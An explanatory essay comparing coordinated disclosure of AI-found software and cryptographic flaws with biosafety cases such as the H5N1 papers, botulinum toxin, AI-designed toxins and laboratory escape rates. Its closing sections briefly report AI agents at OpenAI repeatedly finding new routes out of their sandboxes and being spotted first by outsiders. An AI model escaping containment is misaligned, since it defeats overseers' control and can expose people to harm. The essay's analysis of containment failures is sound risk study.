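The number of reported flaws without a known patch is growing. On 22 May it was about 1,500, since Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings and its dashboard for that day counted 97 patches. By 2 November it was 4,458. Over those 164 days, maintainers released 532 patches, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported no new ones.

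Somebody else may find these flaws first. Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates, and thought it reasonable to expect other researchers using AI to find many of the same ones. This has already happened at least once, when the company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

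AISLE was trying to help, but an attacker could make the same discovery and tell no one. An attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose each of the 4,458 flaws has a 0.1% chance per month of being found by an attacker. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that attackers find at least one in a month is 1 − 0.999^4458, or about 99%, even though most of the flaws would still be unknown to them.

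Sorting the queue by severity reduces the damage if the ratings are right. Among the findings for which Anthropic published both ratings, Claude had rated 438 as medium or low. The outside firms rated 38 of these (8.7%) as high or critical, including three critical flaws that Claude had rated low. These 438 weren't a random sample, so the rate can't be applied to the whole queue. But Claude does rate some serious flaws too low, and these may wait longer than they should.

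The 90-day rule creates a dilemma for flaws that are still unpatched at the deadline. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, and in November it knew of 629 patches. Even allowing for duplicates, several hundred flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were probably still unpatched. Publishing all of them on time would give attackers many working leads, but keeping them secret would remove the pressure that the deadline is meant to create. The policy permits either, because Anthropic can adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances.

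### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic makes hash commitments to its unpublished reports with SHA-3-512, a standard function that turns a document of any length into a string of 512 bits, usually written as 128 letters and digits. Changing one character of the document produces a completely different string. In symbols, if d is the document and H is the function, Anthropic first publishes

h = H(d)

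and later publishes d. Anyone can then calculate H(d) and check that it equals h.

The method works because nobody knows a practical way to reverse the function or to find two documents with the same hash. To cheat, Anthropic would have to prepare two reports with the same hash in advance and later reveal whichever suited it. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take around 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits.

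Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says each document contains the project's name, the location and type of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a separate hash of the demonstration exploit. The fields must be in alphabetical order with no spaces between them, because a single extra space would change the document's hash.

The public ledger had 7,349 entries in November. Each entry becomes more informative in three steps:

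1. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the entry shows only the hash and a date.
2. After it sends the report, the entry also shows the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
3. When the disclosure period ends, the entry shows the project and the type of flaw, and normally links to the original document so that anyone can check the hash.

A hash reveals nothing useful about a long report, but it wouldn't protect a short or predictable one. If Anthropic hashed only a project's name and a type of flaw, an attacker could hash all 50,000 combinations of 1,000 projects and 50 types in well under a second and look for a match. The reports also include descriptions and reproduction steps, which make this kind of guessing infeasible.

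A matching hash doesn't prove that the document is true, that the flaw is serious, or that an AI found it. It also doesn't prove the date in the ledger, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

Someone could also commit to a hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash and by marking the entries it withdraws, so outsiders can count the failures. Outsiders also can't tell from the hashes whether two entries describe the same flaw, because different descriptions of it have different hashes. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of findings reported, after discovering that many findings duplicated others of its own.

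### Do outsiders have to take Anthropic's word?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) questioned the figures Anthropic published in May. He welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but found it odd that almost none had been patched. He suspected "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers replied that he couldn't know this without the details Anthropic had withheld.

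Garrity's check in June supported some of Schneier's concerns. The ledger showed only 27 fixed findings and had not grown in nearly three weeks. Ten others were still undisclosed after more than 90 days, and 168 more were due within a month. A flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, the only one with a public identifier in Anthropic's original announcement, was missing from the ledger.

By November the dashboard listed the FreeBSD flaw and more than 90 public records from the CVE system, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. These records covered flaws in OpenSSL, the Linux kernel and the database PostgreSQL, among others. Outsiders can check these flaws by examining the code, but they still have to trust Anthropic about the number of candidates and about everything it hasn't revealed.

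The published figures on severity ratings are also hard to compare. In May, reviewers assessed findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and confirmed only 62% of them as that serious. In November, Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. The model may have improved, but the May figure includes false alarms, while the November figure covers only findings that made it onto the ledger.

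The queue at every stage would produce a low number of patches, which is a more ordinary explanation than the one Schneier suspected. The ledger can't be used to test his other claim because it records only what Claude models found, and a comparison would require running Claude and other models on the same software. Some of the missing evidence may come from companies in Project Glasswing, which initially worked under confidentiality agreements. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic loosened these in May so that partners could share what they had found.

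### Weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic released more of the evidence when Mythos Preview began finding flaws in the mathematics of encryption. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks. The more damaging one was on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, the model found an attack that cut the work needed to break HAWK's smallest version from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

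The other attack was on AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study weakened versions with fewer. The model sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, so it is impossible in practice even against the weakened cipher.

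Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and notified NIST's public mailing list on the day it published. It released full papers on both attacks and code demonstrating the HAWK attack. Releasing this much was reasonable because nobody was using HAWK and neither result endangered a working system. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the day after Anthropic published.

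Anthropic held back the details of some other results. It described an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that ran in under an hour on a desktop computer, and an attack on six of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent. It said it would publish the LEA results in full after more investigation, because it didn't yet know exactly how much data the attack needed. It didn't give danger as a reason for the delay. Checking was slow here too. The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was right.

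A tool for finding more weaknesses was already public. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on 20 July researchers from Anthropic and several universities had released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks for AI models. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, called the results early but "definitely something to watch". This verdict was milder than the one in June, and the newer work came with much more detail.

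### A secret that caused its own alarm

In its July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model broke encryption that people were using. In November, many people thought this had happened. Anthropic sent drafts of new results to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Word of the results reached other researchers after a mid-November workshop at MIT, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes the weekend of 28 and 29 November, when *The Guardian* reported that AI labs were withholding major findings about encryption, and 21 cryptographers announced the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Rumours spread that an AI company had broken the internet's security.

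Anthropic published its findings on Monday 30 November. The main result was a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It beats older attacks only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions in use, and recommends that organisations continue moving to the new standards.

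The applied cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, criticised Anthropic's handling of the release. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he asks why the company allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Two weeks of secrecy gave the reviewers time to check the work but protected no users, because the attack didn't threaten anyone. In Bostrom's terms, the secrecy created an attention hazard.

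Anthropic could have announced on 16 November that no system in use was affected, which would have prevented most of the alarm. But if a company always announces when a secret result is harmless, people will take its silence as a sign of danger. A company that wants to conceal a real break would therefore have to stay silent about some harmless results too. Keeping the review short and the group of reviewers small would be safer, since the rumours in November started with people who knew that something was coming.

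Anthropic may again have withheld some results. Its statement, reproduced in Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului*, says it was publishing "the most impactful full papers and proofs", which suggests there were others. CIRG asks AI labs to share what they tried and which systems withstood attack, as well as their successes. A failed attack is useful evidence that a cipher is strong, and publishing it carries little risk.

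### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a harder version of this problem in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials would give those details privately to people with a legitimate need.

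Nobody could make this private channel work in time. Those with a legitimate need for the details included flu laboratories and public health agencies in many countries, and someone would have had to decide who qualified, check them and make sure none of them passed the details on. US law made it harder. Research that scientists intend to publish is largely exempt from export controls, but restricting a paper could remove the exemption and make it illegal to send the details to some foreign scientists. Members of the public might also have been able to use freedom-of-information law to obtain any copy the government held. The government can keep research secret by classifying it, but then most of the foreign laboratories that needed the details couldn't have seen them.

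The details had also begun to spread. Fouchier had presented his work at a conference in September, and reviewers and editors had read the full papers. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Both teams revised their papers, and Fouchier made it clearer that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. On 30 March the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The papers appeared in May and June.

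Six of the board's members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, and the board's reversal doesn't show that the details were harmless. In practice, the board had to choose between publishing the papers in full and publishing versions that the intended readers couldn't fully use. Supporters of publication argued that laboratories tracking bird flu could look for the same mutations in wild viruses. That was a real benefit, but unlike a software patch, it didn't make the published method less dangerous.

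### The botulinum sequence

In 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin in about 40 years. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and the existing antitoxins doctors use to treat poisoning seemed not to work well against this one. The researchers published their findings in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but withheld the genetic sequence until an effective treatment was available.

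This resembles coordinated disclosure, with the antitoxin in place of a software patch. In 2015, however, Maslanka and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. By then, other government scientists had published the sequence, about 14 months after the first announcement.

Withholding the sequence was sensible given what the California team believed, and the drawbacks were small compared with the harm it was meant to prevent. But it also made the belief harder to correct, because other scientists couldn't use the sequence to check whether the toxin was really new. A hash commitment could have proved that the team had a particular sequence, but other laboratories would still have needed the bacterium or the sequence itself to learn what the toxin was and how to treat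 it.

### AI-designed toxins

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) came closer to the software model. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, often by comparing them with known ones, and the study tested whether this would catch proteins redesigned by AI. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, used freely available design software to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, including toxins. They wanted variants that had different sequences from the originals but might still work the same way. Screening tools missed many of them.

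The researchers began this work in 2023 and told the makers of the screening software long before they told the public. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. By then, the developers had updated their tools and the researchers had tested them again. On average, the updated tools caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. It's uncertain how dangerous the missed 3% were, because the team worked only on computers and made none of the toxins.

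The researchers published their general method and results but withheld the most sensitive data and code. They sorted this material into tiers by hazard and gave control of it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation that provides the kind of private channel the bird flu papers lacked. IBBIS checks who applicants are and why they need access, and those it approves sign an agreement on how they will use the material.

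A system for sharing the details was easier to build for the screening research than for the bird flu research because fewer people needed them. A handful of developers could improve the screening tools, and the researchers already knew them. Other scientists could learn the main lesson from the published paper. The people who might benefit from the bird flu details were spread across the world's flu laboratories, and the board had to find a solution within months while two journals waited.

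### Who could fix what

| Finding | Who could act on it | What they could do | What was held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws in open-source software | Maintainers, then users | Release and install a patch | Details, normally for up to 135 days |
| Attack on HAWK | Its designers and NIST | Enlarge the keys or withdraw it | The attack, for one or two months |
| Airborne H5N1 | Flu laboratories and health agencies | Watch for similar viruses and prepare vaccines | Methods, for about six months |
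| Botulinum toxin | Public health laboratories | Find an antitoxin that worked | Sequence, for about 14 months |
| AI-designed toxins | Makers of screening software, then DNA companies | Update the screening | Sensitive data and code, with no fixed end date |

A delay is most useful when a few people can remove most of the danger during it. HAWK is the clearest case, because its designers could withdraw it before anyone relied on it. Nearly every flaw in open-source software has a fix, but the maintainers of 680 projects have to do the work, and by November they had completed about an eighth of it. For the bird flu papers, six months was far too short to protect the world's population, so a longer delay would have helped only if the details could have stayed secret.

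The DNA companies are in between, because updated screening software reduces the danger from the published idea but doesn't help at a company that doesn't screen its orders. That is a good reason for Wittmann and colleagues to keep the most hazardous data restricted after the fix, when Anthropic would normally publish. The restriction also means that IBBIS has to judge applicants correctly and prevent leaks for as long as the data stay dangerous, which could be decades.

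## How often do high-containment laboratories fail?

Biologists have contained dangerous material for much longer than AI developers have, so they have a longer record of accidents. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens had about one known infection per 500 laboratory-years, and none spread to anyone else. But the world has thousands of high-containment laboratories, many accidents go unreported, and a few escapes have made many people ill.

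### The four biosafety levels

A biosafety level is a set of equipment and working rules for a laboratory. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more. "High containment" usually means levels 3 and 4.

| Level | Typical material | What the level adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Microbes that don't normally make healthy people ill | Basic hygiene, such as washing hands and cleaning benches |
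| 2 | *Salmonella* | Limited access, gloves, and a safety cabinet for steps that might splash or create a mist |
| 3 | Tuberculosis, SARS | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, and a cabinet for all work with live samples |
| 4 | Ebola, Marburg | Full-body suits with their own air supply or completely sealed cabinets, filtered exhaust air, treated waste water, and a shower on the way out |

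A safety cabinet is a ventilated workbench that draws air away from the worker and filters it. It is the primary barrier, and the room and building around it are the secondary barrier.

These barriers are in series and share a common-cause failure. A worker who is infected without noticing will take off the suit, shower, pass through every door and carry the pathogen home.

The world had 38 level-4 laboratories in 2010–2011, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). Nobody has an official count of level-3 laboratories, but there are probably several thousand. The United States alone had 1,362 in 2008.

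### Escapes and how they came to light

In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, became the last person known to have died of smallpox. She worked a floor above a laboratory that studied the virus and apparently never entered it. Her diagnosis revealed the escape. Manheim and Lewis (2022) write in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* that how the virus reached her is still conjecture.

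Three other escapes went through air or waste systems. At a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, workers removed a filter for cleaning, and a miscommunication led to a release of anthrax over the city. Manheim and Lewis give a death toll of more than 100, while an investigation published in *Science* in 1994 identified 66 deaths. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Outside scientists could not investigate properly until the Soviet Union collapsed. They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

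In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright, England, that a research institute shared with a vaccine company. The first stage of disinfection was known not to kill all the virus, so waste water still contained live virus when it entered the pipes to the final treatment. Nobody had inspected or maintained these old pipes properly, and a review concluded that they had very likely leaked. Cattle on nearby farms fell ill, and tests matched the virus to a laboratory strain. Farmers had to slaughter herds at four sites, and Britain lost meat exports for several months.

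The largest escape came from a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made an animal vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that causes fever and joint pain. In mid-2019 the factory used expired disinfectant, and live bacteria escaped in its exhaust air. The leak was discovered months later, when people at a nearby veterinary institute tested positive. In November 2020 state media reported just over 6,000 infected people. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) gives the number as 10,528.

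Other accidents happened because people wrongly believed that a sample was dead. Scientists often kill, or "inactivate", a pathogen so that they can study it in a lower-level laboratory, which is easier to work in. For 12 years Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, sent out supposedly inactivated anthrax, some of which was alive. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) reports that almost 200 laboratories received live bacteria. The Army learned of the problem in 2015, after a private company found that the bacteria in its sample could grow.

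Dugway's mistake is related to the sampling problem discussed earlier for large files. Laboratories check inactivation by taking a sample of a batch and seeing whether anything grows. Suppose ten spores in a batch survive, scattered at random, and the laboratory tests 5% of the material. The test has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of missing all of them.

SARS, the lung disease that spread through some 30 countries in 2003, escaped from laboratories in three places after that outbreak ended. In Singapore, a student working on West Nile virus caught SARS from contaminated material. In Taiwan, a researcher in a level-4 laboratory cleaned up a spill by hand, not realising the virus in it was still alive. Nautilus' *Infected Monkeys and Other Cautionary Tales from the Biolab* reports that he flew to a conference in Singapore the next day and met at least 90 people before he tested positive.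 Neither man is known to have infected anyone else.

SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and spread. Two researchers caught it from samples that their institute had not fully inactivated and had handled in a level-2 laboratory. Manheim and Lewis report that the first identified case was one researcher's mother, who died. Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases and 747 people exposed.

Some lists of laboratory escapes also include the 1977 influenza epidemic, which infected millions of people. The virus closely resembled strains from more than 20 years earlier, and Manheim and Lewis think people almost certainly reintroduced it. The source could have been a laboratory accident, a trial of a live vaccine or a deliberate release. In a vaccine trial, people would have received the virus on purpose, so the epidemic isn't firm evidence about how often laboratory barriers fail.

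### What the surveys count

Blacksell and colleagues searched medical journals and three online sources for accidents reported between 2000 and 2021, in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. Twelve of the escapes got past the secondary barrier, but most infected nobody.

Few of the infections came from high-containment work. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, caused 154 of the infections, and 109 of those occurred in a single American outbreak among students and staff in teaching and clinical laboratories. Only three infections involved pathogens in the highest risk group.

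Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69.3% of the infections to procedural errors, a category that includes both suspected and confirmed breaches of the rules. *Salmonella* Typhimurium accounts for 150 of the roughly 214 infections in this category, and excluding it lowers the share to about 41%.

In a newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) found 712 infections from 2000 to 2024. Three more years of accidents at the earlier rate would have added only about 45 to Blacksell and colleagues' 309, so most of the increase probably comes from a wider search or different rules for inclusion.

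Manheim and Lewis looked only for events involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards, and found 71 between 1975 and 2016. Their list can't be used to calculate a rate because it mixes infections with exposures that harmed nobody, includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and comes from a search they describe as non-systematic. Its table also contains errors, such as listing smallpox as a bacterium. They call the list a lower bound on the number of incidents in the United States, and think it may miss even more elsewhere.

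American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, must report every theft, loss and release. In its latest annual report, for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered organisations and 273 reports of releases. None of these releases led to illness or to spread outside a laboratory. There were no thefts. Eight of the nine reported losses were errors in the records, and in the ninth case the organisation recovered the missing material.

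The 273 "releases" in this system include events such as a spill or a torn glove that might have exposed one worker. The absence of illness is only weak evidence of a low risk. If each of the 230 organisations had a 0.2% chance of an infection per year, there would still be about a 63% chance of a year with no infections at any of them.

### How much is human error?

Klotz examined two sets of American reports. Human error caused 594 of 749 incidents (79.3%) reported to the select agent programme from 2009 to 2015, and 86 of 128 (67.2%) reported to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 2004 to 2017. He concludes that even an excellent building won't prevent escapes.

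Klotz defines human error broadly, including needle injuries, dropped containers and animal bites. Better training isn't the only way to reduce these errors, because some have engineering solutions. Klotz points out that workers could use blunt plastic needles when they only need to move liquid between containers, and could carry samples on a cart instead of by hand.

The percentages also cover only incidents that somebody noticed. Klotz found 11 infections in the NIH reports, and human error was the confirmed cause of only three. In the other eight, neither the worker nor the institution knew how the infection happened. The accidents that people notice and report may therefore differ from the ones that infect them.

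Klotz and Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that assessed the risks of this research for the US government, disagree about whether the data are good enough. Gryphon borrowed error rates from transport, chemical plants and nuclear power because it found no comprehensive study of human reliability in biological laboratories. Klotz thinks the American incident reports would have been sufficient. Those reports show which kinds of accident are common, but they don't record how many times workers used a needle without hurting themselves, so they can't be used to calculate the chance of an error per use. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), by Ritterson and Casagrande, two members of the Gryphon team, calls for research to fill such gaps.

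### Missing reports and missing denominators

The worldwide failure rate of high-containment laboratories is unknown. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023). Even a complete list of accidents wouldn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many level-3 laboratories exist.

Canada made reporting mandatory, so its unusually good records give an idea of how much the published record leaves out. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections. Blacksell and colleagues found only three Canadian infections between 2000 and 2021, so their search missed at least six of the nine incidents.

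Manheim and Lewis write that people often do not report accidents because workers expect blame even when they followed the rules, laboratories may lose funding, and governments want to protect their reputations. Much of what they found for 2003 to 2006 came from the Sunshine Project, a campaign group that requested records from American universities, only a fraction of which supplied them. The number of known accidents in those years therefore depends on who asked for records as well as how safely people worked.

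Some laboratory-acquired infections never enter the records because nobody recognises them. A worker who develops a fever in winter, for example, may seem to have caught it outside the laboratory. *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* (Rozell, 2015) cites an estimate that 5% to 15% of laboratory escapes would go undetected. Routine testing of laboratory workers could find some of these infections, and *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) examines how much that would reduce the risk.

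SEJ's *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents* describes the select agent programme's first annual report, which counted 199 possible exposures in 2015. The 2024 figure of 273 releases is higher, but we can't tell from these counts whether laboratories became more careless or reported incidents more honestly.

### From one laboratory-year to a thousand

The best-known failure rate comes from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They counted four infections in American level-3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives

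4 / 2,044 = 0.196%, or about 0.2% a year

They describe this as a minimum. The four infections all happened at level 3, but the 2,044 laboratory-years also include levels 2 and 4, because separate figures weren't public. Counting only the level-3 years would make the rate higher. However, the figure counts registered organisations, and one organisation can run several laboratories, which would make the rate per laboratory lower. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

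The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only four infections. If infections happen independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.5% a year.

One hundred laboratories working for ten years make 1,000 laboratory-years. By the repeated-exposure formula from the first section, the chance of at least one infection is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 86%

The chance of at least one infection ranges from about 41% to 99% across the confidence interval for the yearly rate. The expected number of infections at the central rate is two. If infections cluster, for example because several laboratories use the same faulty equipment, the expected number stays at two but the chance of none rises.

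Lipsitch and Inglesby also give a rate per worker. Laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about one infection per 100 years of full-time work, or 1% a year. This rate for one worker is higher than the 0.2% for a whole laboratory, so either those laboratories were less safe or, more likely, the two sets of records differ in what they include.

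### Why an infection isn't an outbreak

The chance of an epidemic is lower than the 86% chance of an infection, because many dangerous pathogens, including anthrax and *Brucella*, rarely or never pass from person to person. Merler and colleagues note that American laboratories reported 11 infections with select agents from 2004 to 2010, none of which killed anyone or spread.

Even a contagious disease often dies out by chance. Suppose that each infected person infects R others on average, and that the number varies randomly around R in the simplest way (a Poisson distribution). The chance q that an outbreak starting from one person dies out then satisfies

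q = e^(R(q − 1))

If R is 1.5, the smallest solution is q = 0.42, so a single infection has a 58% chance of causing a sustained outbreak. If a few people cause most of the infections, as happened with SARS, many chains end with the first person, and the chance falls to about 10% for the same R. Quickly isolating the infected worker reduces it further.

Lipsitch and Inglesby use a range of 5% to 60% for the chance that a laboratory infection with a transmissible influenza virus starts a pandemic. They multiply this by a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year, which gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year of causing a pandemic. Klotz identified only 14 laboratories that were creating or studying versions of bird flu that spread through the air between mammals. At these rates, 14 such laboratories would have about a 24% chance of at least one infection over ten years,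 and a 1.4% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that a containment failure could kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people, a range they corrected in a 2015 erratum from between 2 million and 1.4 billion. The upper figure assumes a virus that spreads like ordinary pandemic flu and kills 60% of the people it infects, as bird flu does among known human cases. They acknowledge that the true fatality rate could be below 1%.

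### Estimates that differ by a factor of millions

Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu paper the previous section discussed, objected that average figures didn't apply to his laboratory because his staff had long training, worked in pairs when handling animals and used a specially designed building. He calculated a chance of infection of one in ten million per worker per year, or one in a million per year for a laboratory with ten workers. *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015) compares this figure with two others, for 30 laboratories over ten years. The last column extends Klotz's calculation to 100 laboratories.

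| Yearly chance of an infection per laboratory | Where the figure comes from | 30 laboratories, 10 years | 100 laboratories, 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | American infection reports | 45% | 86% |
| 0.02% | Klotz's guess for a laboratory with rigorous safety practices | 5.8% | 18% |
| 0.0001% | Fouchier's calculation for his own laboratory | 0.03% | 0.1% |

According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, Fouchier's analysis implies one laboratory pandemic every 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies one every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work by a single laboratory. The estimates start from the same data but differ by a factor of at least three million.

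Fouchier is right that a rate based mostly on other pathogens may be too high for a well-run influenza laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that extra containment, vaccines and antiviral drugs could reduce the danger. But nobody could establish a risk of one in a million by counting accidents, because 95% confidence would require about three million laboratory-years without an infection. Such a figure has to come from assumptions about how much each precaution helps, and it will be far too low if the precautions can fail together.

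Gryphon's estimate lies between these extremes. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports it as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident anywhere in American research of this type would cause a pandemic.

All these estimates also cover research done under older rules. In May 2025 a US executive order paused federal funding for the most dangerous experiments of this kind while officials wrote a new policy, and the rules changed again in 2026. The total risk depends on how many laboratories there are and what work they are allowed to do, so it can change even if each laboratory is as safe as before.

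### AI safety levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, loosely on biosafety levels. As in a laboratory, each higher level required stricter protection. Level 1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse.

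Biologists usually know which pathogen they are about to handle, so they can choose the laboratory before the sample arrives. An AI developer, however, has to test a new model before anyone knows what level of protection it needs. In May 2025 Anthropic dealt with this uncertainty by applying level-3 protection to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed it.

Biologists also make mistakes when they don't know what they are handling. In Beijing and at Dugway, people thought the material was dead and used barriers suited to dead material, but it was alive. Manheim and Lewis also list an American university that handled Ebola material at level 2 in 2005–2006 because it was misclassified. Anthropic's test incidents were similar, since both the developer and its contractor wrongly believed the machines had no internet connection.

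### Where the two records agree

AI developers share several of the laboratories' weaknesses, and both can fail without any unusual technical fault. People at OpenAI ignored or misunderstood warnings, much as managers at Pirbright failed to maintain pipes that they knew carried live virus.

A shared supplier can also spread one mistake widely. In 2004 and 2005 a supplier of test kits sent thousands of laboratories samples of H2N2 influenza, the type that caused the 1957 pandemic, though nobody was infected. Manheim and Lewis also describe a "foolproof" chamber for exposing animals to airborne pathogens, invented at Texas A&M University. A researcher there caught *Brucella* while cleaning it in 2006, and workers at two other universities were exposed in incidents involving the same chamber that year. Similarly, a single firm built the faulty tests behind all of Anthropic's incidents.

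Outsiders often noticed failures first, both in laboratories and in AI containment. A private company discovered live anthrax from Dugway, and Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Detection also often took months, as at Lanzhou and in Anthropic's earliest case. These patterns are a reason to doubt any organisation that reports no failures, especially if nobody outside it has checked.

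Independent oversight is difficult in both fields. The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* reported that in 2017 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the select agent programme for a lack of independence. The two agencies that run the programme also operate laboratories that it has to inspect. AI developers face even less outside inspection, and most of what the public knows about their incidents comes from the developers themselves.

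### Where a pathogen is a poor model

The most important difference is that an AI agent can look for a way out, while a virus can't. Once engineers replace a leaking pipe in a laboratory, that route stays closed until something else wears out or someone makes a mistake. When OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used, the agents found another within about a day. A yearly failure rate makes sense for a laboratory whose staff and equipment change slowly, but much less for a sandbox that has to hold a more capable model every few months.

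The laboratory record is a better guide to stored outputs, such as an exploit in quarantine. A stored file is inert, like a frozen sample, so whether it stays contained depends on the people who handle it. But a stolen file is easy to copy, whereas someone who steals a pathogen has to keep it alive and grow more of it.

Health officials can sometimes contain a pathogen after it escapes. After a researcher in the United States died of plague in 2009, doctors gave preventive antibiotics to 30 other laboratory members, one person in his household and 61 other close contacts, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*. A leaked file leaves no comparable list of contacts. It also doesn't die out by chance, although it spreads or causes harm only if someone chooses to pass it on or use it.

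Computer records give AI developers an advantage over biologists. Anthropic could search its old test runs for attacks on real organisations, but a biology laboratory can't replay the last ten years to see which needle or draught of air infected a worker. AI developers could therefore publish failure rates, with denominators, if they agreed on what counts as a failure and kept logs that the agents couldn't alter.

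Independent rediscovery, as with AISLE and the OpenSSL flaw, is also a bigger problem in software than in virology. Natural evolution or another laboratory could produce a virus like Fouchier's, but neither can search as quickly or cheaply as thousands of copies of a model.

Software flaws are easier to fix than disease outbreaks, at least where maintainers have time to fix them. OpenBSD's maintainers could correct their flaw by changing a few lines of code, while a new vaccine takes at least months to develop, test and manufacture, and then billions of people may need it.
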